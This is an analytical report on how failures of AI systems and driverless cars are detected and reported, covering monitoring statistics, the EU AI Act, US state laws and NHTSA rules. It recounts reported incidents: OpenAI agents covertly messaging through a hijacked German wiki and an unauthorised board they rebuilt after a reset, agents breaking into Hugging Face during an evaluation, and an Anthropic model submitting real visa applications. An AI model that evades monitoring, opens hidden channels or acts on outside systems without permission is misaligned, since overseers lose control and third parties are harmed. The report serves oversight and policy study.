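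In an invented example, an AI system reads scans for a group of hospitals where 200 patients a year have cancer. The hospitals expect it to miss 10 per cent, or 20. After a change of scanner, it starts to miss 40 per cent in one group of patients, who have 20 of the 200 cancers. The expected total rises only from 20 to 26. A system still performing as approved would miss 26 or more in about one year in ten, so the total gives little cause for alarm. In the affected group, however, expected misses rise from two to eight, and eight or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 2,400.

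To find this, an analyst must know which group each patient belongs to and eventually learn the correct diagnosis for the patients the system cleared. Individual reports of harm do not provide this information for the whole population. Even if doctors reported all eight cases, each would look like an error the hospitals had expected. The analyst must also correct for the number of groups tested.

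*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) cites research on clinical models that perform worse for particular demographic groups. A gradual decline in performance is just as hard to recognise from individual cases, because no single day separates the good period from the bad one. A hospital could track the decline with a cumulative-sum test, but only if it regularly checks a sample of the system's negative results.

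Many people also use general-purpose chatbots for medical help. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. Harm from a chatbot's advice may therefore never appear in the FDA's medical device records, however often it happens.

### OpenAI's agents and the German wiki

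An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task. In spring 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. They produced roughly 18,000 posts in two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts, which no monitoring had caught. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had acted in ways the company did not intend. TNW, citing Reuters, adds that the company's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything in public.

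OpenAI seems to have assumed that agents would communicate only through channels it had given them, or that it would notice if they didn't. The number of posts is a poor measure of how often this assumption failed. Once one agent has left a message, others can find it and reply, so 18,000 posts could have come from a single discovery. A better measure would be the number of separate times agents began using the site without having learned about it from other agents.

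In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Here too, outsiders disclosed the problem first. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

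In both cases, many agents from the same developer found somewhere to exchange messages without permission. This is a strong reason to look for a shared cause, but public statements do not establish one. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. TNW reports that neither OpenAI nor the European Commission has publicly addressed whether the same is true of the agents on the wiki. METR concluded that the July attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the evaluation was scored, but a similar aim would not explain every use of a message board. The two groups of agents might have shared a model, a training method, a badly configured test environment or only a developer.

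The wiki was still a useful precursor. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from it, but it showed that agents could coordinate through a channel their developer was not watching. This happened again in July, with much worse results. If OpenAI had recognised the behaviour in spring, it would have had reason to carry out an extent-of-cause review and search its other tests for unauthorised channels. The review would have needed to look for the behaviour in general, because searching for posts on that wiki would not have found the other message board.

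### Indicators tied to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For each important claim, the operator can choose an indicator, a measurement that should change if the claim stops being true. For example, a safety case for driverless taxis might include the claim that a car stays still until a school bus has withdrawn its stop arm. The indicator would be the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses. Waymo's engineers used a similar measure when they investigated the rising rate of violations in October 2025.

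Another claim might be that remote workers answer the software's questions correctly. Staff could check a sample of answers against the video and count the wrong ones. An operator who measured only the software's decisions could have missed the weakness behind the event of 12 January, when a remote worker gave a wrong answer to a suitable question from the software.

Indicators can also show how much evidence a company needs before declaring that a fix has worked. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the true figure were 3,000, the zero-failure rule would require ten weeks without a violation, or 30,000 encounters, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below one in 10,000. Waymo said on 5 December that the fix was sufficient, 18 days after it was completed. Even with no violations in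 those 18 days, the company could have shown with the same confidence only that the rate was below about one in 2,600.

An indicator can cover only a claim that somebody thought to write down. Probably nobody had an indicator for agents posting on disused wikis, although a broader one, such as the number of outside sites that agents write to, could have revealed the posts. Measurements can also share the faults of the system they check. If a car's software fails to recognise a school bus, it may not record the encounter, and the calculated violation rate will be too low. The cameras on Austin's buses were valuable because they did not depend on Waymo's software.

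This problem is harder to avoid with chatbots, because someone has to judge whether each answer was acceptable. People cannot read millions of conversations, so developers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the two models may make the same errors.

### Logs

The details that NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025 are a good guide to what a log should contain. For each event, the agency wanted the software version, the exact time and place, any request for remote assistance, and video covering at least 30 seconds before and after the violation. It also asked for a reconstruction of the software's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move. These predictions are essential because the fault described in the recall came from a change in the prediction method, which video would not show.

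Investigators can use the software version to compare violation rates before and after an update. GM's investigators lacked this kind of information for years because an engineer had changed the ignition switch without changing its part number. NHTSA also asked how Waymo had first learned of each event. If Waymo had learned of most events through citations or complaints, its internal monitoring would be missing events that other people could see.

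A complete log is of little use if nobody looks in it for the right thing, as happened with the printout at Salem. OpenAI's monitoring missed thousands of posts that the company's agents left on a website over two months. Operators can fairly easily automate a search for a known problem, such as a car moving while a stop arm was out. Writing a search for behaviour that nobody has imagined is much harder, so operators also need people to read a random sample of ordinary records.

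Outsiders rarely see the logs. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that NHTSA's filing for the new inquiry marks the total number of incidents as confidential. The site names no author, so this is a weak source. If it is correct, the public knows that most of the violations came after the fix but not how many there were. News coverage has not supplied the total either. In November 2026, Reuters still cited 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, although the school districts had reported 23 and nine in January.

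### Grouping similar reports

Outside researchers therefore rely heavily on published accounts. One of the largest collections is the AI Incident Database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented it as an equivalent of the databases that airlines and investigators use. Anyone can submit an article about harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Editors review each submission and either link it to an existing incident record or create a new one. An early entry linked 18 reports about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes under one incident number.

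Editors make these links by hand, which becomes slow as the number of articles grows. Russo and colleagues tested whether software could suggest the right incident for a report, using an October 2024 copy of the database that contained 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. Their program converts each report's title and text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for every incident, and ranks the incidents by how similar their numbers are to the report's.

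The team used three-quarters of the reports to train the models and half of the rest, 475 reports, to test them. The best model put the correct incident among its first three suggestions 98 per cent of the time, while a standard word-matching method did so 58 per cent of the time. When the best model had only the titles, its result fell to 77 per cent. As the training set grew in five steps, the share of reports with the correct incident among the first three suggestions went from 92 to 94 per cent, fell to 88, and then rose to 95, where it stayed. Russo and colleagues nevertheless say that performance consistently improved as they added training data.

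Such a tool could save an editor a lot of time, but finding repeated failures is much harder than matching articles about one event. Two newspapers writing about the same robot accident will usually mention the same company, town and number of injured people, while two failures with one cause may share none of these details. A driver whose engine stalled and a family whose airbags did not inflate would have described GM's ignition fault in different words. The tool could also wrongly match failures with different causes, since articles about Waymo's violations in September and January would look almost identical even though the immediate causes differed. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing texts by meaning may miss causes that the texts do not describe.

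The test also did not cover how to decide whether a report describes something new, which is the most important decision for an unanticipated failure. Every report in it already belonged to an incident in the database, so there was always a correct match to find. The program only ranks old incidents. An editor could set a minimum similarity and treat anything below it as new, but the experiment did not measure how often this would misclassify reports.

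The database has a category, called variants, for events with similar causes and harms, but assigning events to it by cause requires technical information that news articles seldom provide. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that only 48 had a public response from a developer, deployer or other party involved. The editors had begun collecting such responses to add technical detail, but only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since then had one. Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose of helping developers avoid each other's technical mistakes, and consider it more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react.

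### Separating harm from exposure

The number of incidents in a database can grow for at least three reasons: the systems have become more dangerous, more people are using them, or journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how quickly each has changed.

The analyst begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best evidence available. A direct and authoritative source, such as official crash filings, gives the most confidence, followed by a combination of indirect measures and then by expert judgement. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst makes no estimate.

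Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and Mengesha and colleagues classify a problem by the trends in rate and exposure. The problem is escalating if both are rising and receding if both are falling. If exposure is rising while the rate falls, it is mitigating, because existing safeguards may be working. If the rate is rising while exposure falls, it is concentrating, since fewer people face a greater danger.

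One test of the method covered conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases. For 2025 it found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Almost all of the increase in cases, which at face value was at least five-thousandfold in a year, must come from entries that represent many conversations at once. Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people, up from two, and even that rise may partly reflect the publicity given to early lawsuits. Of the other six entries, three described safety tests in which researchers had obtained harmful answers, and three were composite accounts based on sources such as a statement from OpenAI about its users.

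Exposure is just as hard to estimate, and even small uncertainties can hide a trend. In another invented example, the number of harmful conversations doubles in a year while the total number of conversations triples. Harm per conversation falls to two-thirds, which suggests that safeguards are improving. But each of the four estimates, for harm and exposure in each year, could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Mengesha and colleagues treat such errors as independent and multiplicative, so the combined uncertainty is 2 raised to the power √4, or a factor of four. The true level could be anywhere from one-sixth to about 2.7 times what it was, so the analyst cannot tell whether the chatbots have become safer.

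Reported cases reflect the trend accurately only if the same share of cases is reported in both years. If a developer started publishing figures it used to keep private, the reported total would rise even if the actual number of cases had not changed.

Failure rates should be easier to measure for school buses than for chatbots, because an encounter with a stopped bus is a clear event that a car can record. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one. Using those counts for the weeks before and after 17 November 2025, investigators could calculate how much the fix had reduced the violation rate. They could also tell whether most violations came after the fix because the fault persisted or mainly because that period covered many more weeks of driving.

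## What developers of AI systems must report

NHTSA could demand Waymo's encounter counts because US law already gave the agency authority over cars. Developers of general-purpose AI models had no comparable duties until the European Union's first rules took effect in August 2025, followed by California's in January 2026. Most AI-specific reporting rules apply only after harm occurs, so a system can fail many times in a way its developer never expected before anyone has to tell a regulator.

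### The EU's definition and the duties for high-risk systems

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
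- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the definition in EU medical device law, this one leaves out near misses.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that affects people in several member states.

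The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Workers at Salem may have destroyed evidence of the cause when they lubricated the breakers.

Article 73 would apply broadly under the European Commission's draft guidance. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, an indirect causal link between the AI system and the harm is enough. A wrong medical analysis would count even if the patient was harmed only after a doctor acted on it. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that deployers, the organisations that use a system, would have 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as for medical devices,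 the provider would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep checking, after sale, whether their high-risk systems still meet the Act's requirements. They must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. This data could reveal a rising error rate that no single case would show, but the Article does not itself require providers to send their findings to a regulator.

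### Whether Article 73 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were neither delayed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, Article 73 has therefore applied since then.

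Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to in practice yet, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the delayed part of Chapter III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. It adds that the Act will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment system that went on sale in 2026 and never changed significantly might therefore never come under Article 73.

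The guidance also appears to be unfinished. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not open a consultation on the draft until 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A document published by the Council of the EU in late 2025 still listed it as in preparation. Mondaq's account of the guidelines the Commission had issued by August 2026 does not include it.

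### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching it a year later. The Omnibus left the duty in place.

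The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
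| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

These limits apply to the first report. Under the Code, a company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

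The five-day category is unusual because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the harms listed in Article 3(49). A voluntary code cannot expand a legal definition, so a signatory could commit to reporting a breach that the Act does not require it to report.

### Does the exemption for testing cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before a company puts it on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, therefore concludes that the breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. He adds that Article 55 covers only providers of models already on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

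Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. One possible argument for reporting is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked a real company, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial, outside a laboratory or simulation, that gathers data on a system's intended use. An accidental escape from a simulation does not fit that definition well, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision would apply to such an escape.

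Another argument is that using a model internally can amount to putting it on the market. The Commission told MLex that this might be so and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, give the argument some support. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a private evaluation is such a process, but this is harder to argue once agents have entered another company's computers.

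OpenAI said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for that model under Article 55, and the exemption might apply only to the unreleased model.

A Commission official offered a compromise, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This would make the breach reportable. But Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate a model and secure it adequately, and those duties would begin only after the escape they might have prevented.

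Küsters has the stronger argument about the unreleased model if only the Act's wording is considered. But the Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a break-in harms its victim just as much when the model responsible has not been released. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not give companies enough legal certainty.

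Even if the exemption does not apply, the breach must be reported only if it led to one of the listed harms. Damage to Hugging Face's systems might qualify as serious harm to property, and exposure of personal data might involve a breach of fundamental rights obligations, but both are open to argument. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches is a much closer match. EU data protection law may also have required Hugging Face, as the company holding the data, to file a separate report, normally within 72 hours. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that this duty is the same whether or not the attacker is human.

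The German wiki incident is a weaker case for mandatory reporting. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds no obvious match between it and the Act's definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and messages on a disused wiki are far from serious harm to property. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that outside researchers found some agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the site. But an attempt is not clearly a serious breach, so the five-day limit may not have applied either.

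### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI notified the Commission about the Hugging Face attack. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving the notification on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had identified its own agents as the probable attackers on 20 July. If the five-day reporting period began then, the notification was on time. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether OpenAI considered itself obliged to send it.

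News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story published on 7 September, states that Regnier confirmed OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported it. ABC Color, using a story from the Spanish agency EFE, quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission was fully aware of the incident and had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. Reuters and EFE both understood him to mean the wiki, which makes it more likely that OpenAI sent something about it. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI had not filed a formal report of a serious incident, but its article does not say so.

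Even if OpenAI did file a report about the wiki, the report's legal basis is unknown. Regnier did not name an Article or say when the report arrived. The date matters because the agents were active on the wiki from 11 May to 2 July, and Regnier confirmed the report only two months later. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. The Code makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just acknowledged publicly that it needed to disclose more.

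OpenAI handled a third case differently. In September, independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about this but had received no formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was no serious incident to report. But if the agents did try to exploit a flaw, the attempt was part of a pattern that also included the wiki and Hugging Face cases, though it may still not have been reportable by itself.

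### Critical safety incidents under US state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on reporting AI incidents, but several states have. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

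New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours from the time a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that both laws, and Illinois's SB 315, use the same definition. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
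- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

Only the last category can apply when nobody has been harmed. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

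Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach was arguably not reportable under this test. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the breach probably met the condition about evaluations. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but that might have been a direct attempt to complete the task, with no effort to hide it. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

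They were writing in July, before OpenAI had described the breach in detail, but its later presentation did little to strengthen the case for deception. Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem, since the agents seem to have acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI would have had to find those passages among millions of records. The wiki case fits the definition even less well, because messages on a public website are not well hidden and the edits gave little evidence of a catastrophic risk.

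New York's shorter deadline therefore makes little difference to incidents of this kind. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so even a prompt report might not help a regulator connect two incidents.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could include unauthorised message boards before they caused any harm, but only if the developer had noticed them and thought them relevant to catastrophic risk.

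### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA's Standing General Order sets separate federal reporting requirements for driverless cars. The version that took effect in June 2025 requires the makers and operators it names to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. They have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Each month, they must also report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles in which property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

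The order gives NHTSA a steady supply of comparable data, but it covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's school-bus recall came under the older duty to report safety defects, which does not depend on a collision.

United Nations rules, which many countries use to approve vehicles but the United States does not, are broader in one respect. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers must monitor these systems in use and report critical incidents to the authority that approved them. The regulation's examples are a collision with another road user and a "potential safety-relevant gap". A gap could be a situation that the manufacturer's analysis left out, so manufacturers may have to report one before it causes a crash. But the regulation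 does not define a gap precisely, and the lane-keeping systems it covers are much simpler than a driverless taxi. The UN has since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving that would also require reports on systems in use.

The AI Act will add little here. Mondaq explains that it largely leaves cars, aircraft and trains to the laws that already govern them.

### Would a company have to report a pattern?

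Küsters describes an August talk in which OpenAI staff explained that agents had turned an internal software distribution tool into a shared message board. OpenAI found the board after an unrelated outage, reset it and closed the weaknesses that had made it possible. Within two days, a model that was still running had rebuilt it. The agents went back to sharing ways of exploiting computer systems, which eventually led them to Hugging Face.

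When the board reappeared, OpenAI had a repeated failure that its safeguards were not designed for and its first fix had not removed. As far as is known, nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. The board met none of the conditions in Article 3(49), and even if it had met one, the testing exemption might have applied. In California, OpenAI would have had to report the failure only if it had judged that the agents were deceiving the company and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

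Critics of the draft guidance on Article 73 object that it assumes a single system failing once. The guidance will not apply directly to general-purpose models, but the Act's definition of a serious incident, which Article 55 also uses, rests on the same assumption. It refers to an incident or malfunction of "an AI system", which fits a faulty medical analysis much better than hundreds of agents sharing what they have learned. The definition includes indirect causes, which makes it easier to report harm that passes through several steps, but it still requires a harm.

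The Act addresses repetition in one place, its definition of "widespread infringement". One form is unlawful conduct by the same operator, with common features, occurring at the same time in at least three member states. The conduct need only be likely to harm people's collective interests. However, Article 73 mentions widespread infringements only when it sets the deadline for reporting a serious incident, so a widespread infringement probably shortens that deadline without creating a separate reporting duty.

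A breach of fundamental rights can also exist only as a pattern across many decisions. For example, a recruitment system might assess 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications and recommend 150 of the men and 100 of the women for interview. No single rejection would look suspicious, but if the system treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 times. The gap could give the provider reason to suspect a serious incident, though it would not prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer can sometimes justify a difference. The provider would most likely discover the gap through its monitoring under Article 72.

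Article 20 comes closest to requiring providers of high-risk systems to report a pattern of failures that has not caused harm. A provider that learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities, even if no one has been injured. However, Article 20 is in the delayed part of the Act and does not cover general-purpose models.

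The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for companies that have signed it. Hennis identifies three places where it refers to near misses, a term the Act never uses. Signatories use near misses to help identify systemic risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model because of them. They must give the AI Office the updated documents. When they report a serious incident, they must also describe any related patterns found in their monitoring, which may include near misses. The regulator can therefore learn of a series of harmless events, but only through a revised document or after a more serious event, and the company decides whether the series is important enough.

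For a repeated, unanticipated behaviour that has not yet caused harm, the duty to report depends mainly on the kind of product:

| System | Relevant duty | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI in the EU | Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Yes, if a significant increase threatens the balance of benefit and risk |
| Medical AI in the US | FDA malfunction reports | Yes, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury |
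| Driverless cars in the US | NHTSA defect reports | Yes, once the maker determines that there is a safety defect |
| Automated lane keeping under UN rules | Regulation 157 | Probably, if it reveals a safety-relevant gap |
| Other high-risk AI in the EU | AI Act, Article 20 | Yes, if it presents a risk, but not before December 2027 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU | AI Act, Article 55 | No, although the Code may require a signatory to update its documents |
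| Frontier models in California and, from 2027, New York | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if it involves deception that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under Article 91, the AI Office can also demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered about the summer's break-ins insufficient.

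On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe, and which models were responsible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall view, partly because developers did not always know what their agents were doing. It had learned of some cases from the press. Even complete answers would give the AI Office only a count, with no measure of exposure.

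## Which reporting practices carry over to AI

The nuclear rule on shared causes does not require plants to report failures that their design analysis already allowed for. This exclusion is possible because every plant has such an analysis and the regulator has read it. AI developers have no analysis as complete, though several kinds of document could partly serve the same purpose.

### What could stand in for a design basis

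A driverless car's operating domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, in which its maker intends it to drive itself. If a car drives itself outside those conditions, an outsider can tell that something unplanned has happened. The domain is much less useful for recognising failures that happen within those conditions. For example, when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses on ordinary city streets, outsiders recognised the failures because the cars had broken traffic law.

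A medical device's intended purpose states what the device is for and which patients it should be used on. European makers must also state a baseline for minor incidents and side effects. This baseline is the stand-in closest to a predicted failure rate, though an overall rate can hide a problem in a small group of patients.

A safety case is closer to a reactor's design analysis because it consists of claims that events can contradict. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers of the most capable models write a "national security case" before releasing one. The top claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. A narrower supporting claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit flaws in real systems. The evidence could be a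 study comparing novices with and without access to the model. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case, whether or not it caused harm.

This definition resembles the "outside the design basis" criterion that the NRC dropped. Unlike that criterion, it would let a developer reduce its reporting by claiming less. Ortega suggests that a government agency review each case and insist on broad claims, including the claim that the list of risks is complete. Any new kind of serious threat would contradict that claim. He does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and his proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach.

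Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules are the easiest stand-in for outsiders to use, because anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with them. But they describe what the developer wants, and developers know that their models sometimes break them. A violation is therefore a failure, but outsiders can't tell whether it was unanticipated unless the developer has stated how often it expects violations.

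General-purpose models are the hardest case because nobody can list their uses. Unlike reactor designers, who choose the events they will analyse, chatbot developers face new requests from users every day. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) add in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies adapting a model for their own products can accidentally weaken its safety features. The original developer may not have anticipated the resulting failure, but the adapting company might have found it with a simple test.

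### Reporting systems in nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies each system by its purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the incident came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report.

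They found that few systems are used both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies responsible. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, and they may be punished for doing so if the system also holds companies responsible. Industries therefore tend to run separate systems, with compulsory reports of severe harm going to a regulator and voluntary reports of lesser events often going to a body that cannot impose penalties.

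Wei and Heim see pesticides as a useful parallel for AI because the harm is spread among many people. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories each see part of it. As an example of what several sources can achieve, an earlier, longer version of the paper (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed.

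Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison is better evidence of how to build such a system than of how likely one is to work. They also did not assess whether the benefits for AI would justify the cost.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find disagreement about whether an event without harm is an incident, what a report is for, and who should monitor systems that several companies run together. They think the most important gap is the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting AI incidents, and they offer guidelines and a report template as a start.

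### Reporting a dangerous condition before harm

Harmless events are far more common than harmful ones. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. To use harmless events, an industry needs a reporting trigger that staff can recognise without predicting what might have happened. Ortega criticises the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms, because it requires such a prediction. For example, a developer's response team may have no water treatment expert to judge whether an attack on a treatment plant could plausibly endanger anyone.

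Genetic engineering laboratories have a simpler trigger for reporting. They must tell the US National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to getting ill. A similar rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent acts on an outside system it had no permission to use.

AI developers already have some of the records they would need. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the events itself. An escape rule would have covered the first application, even though nobody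 was harmed.

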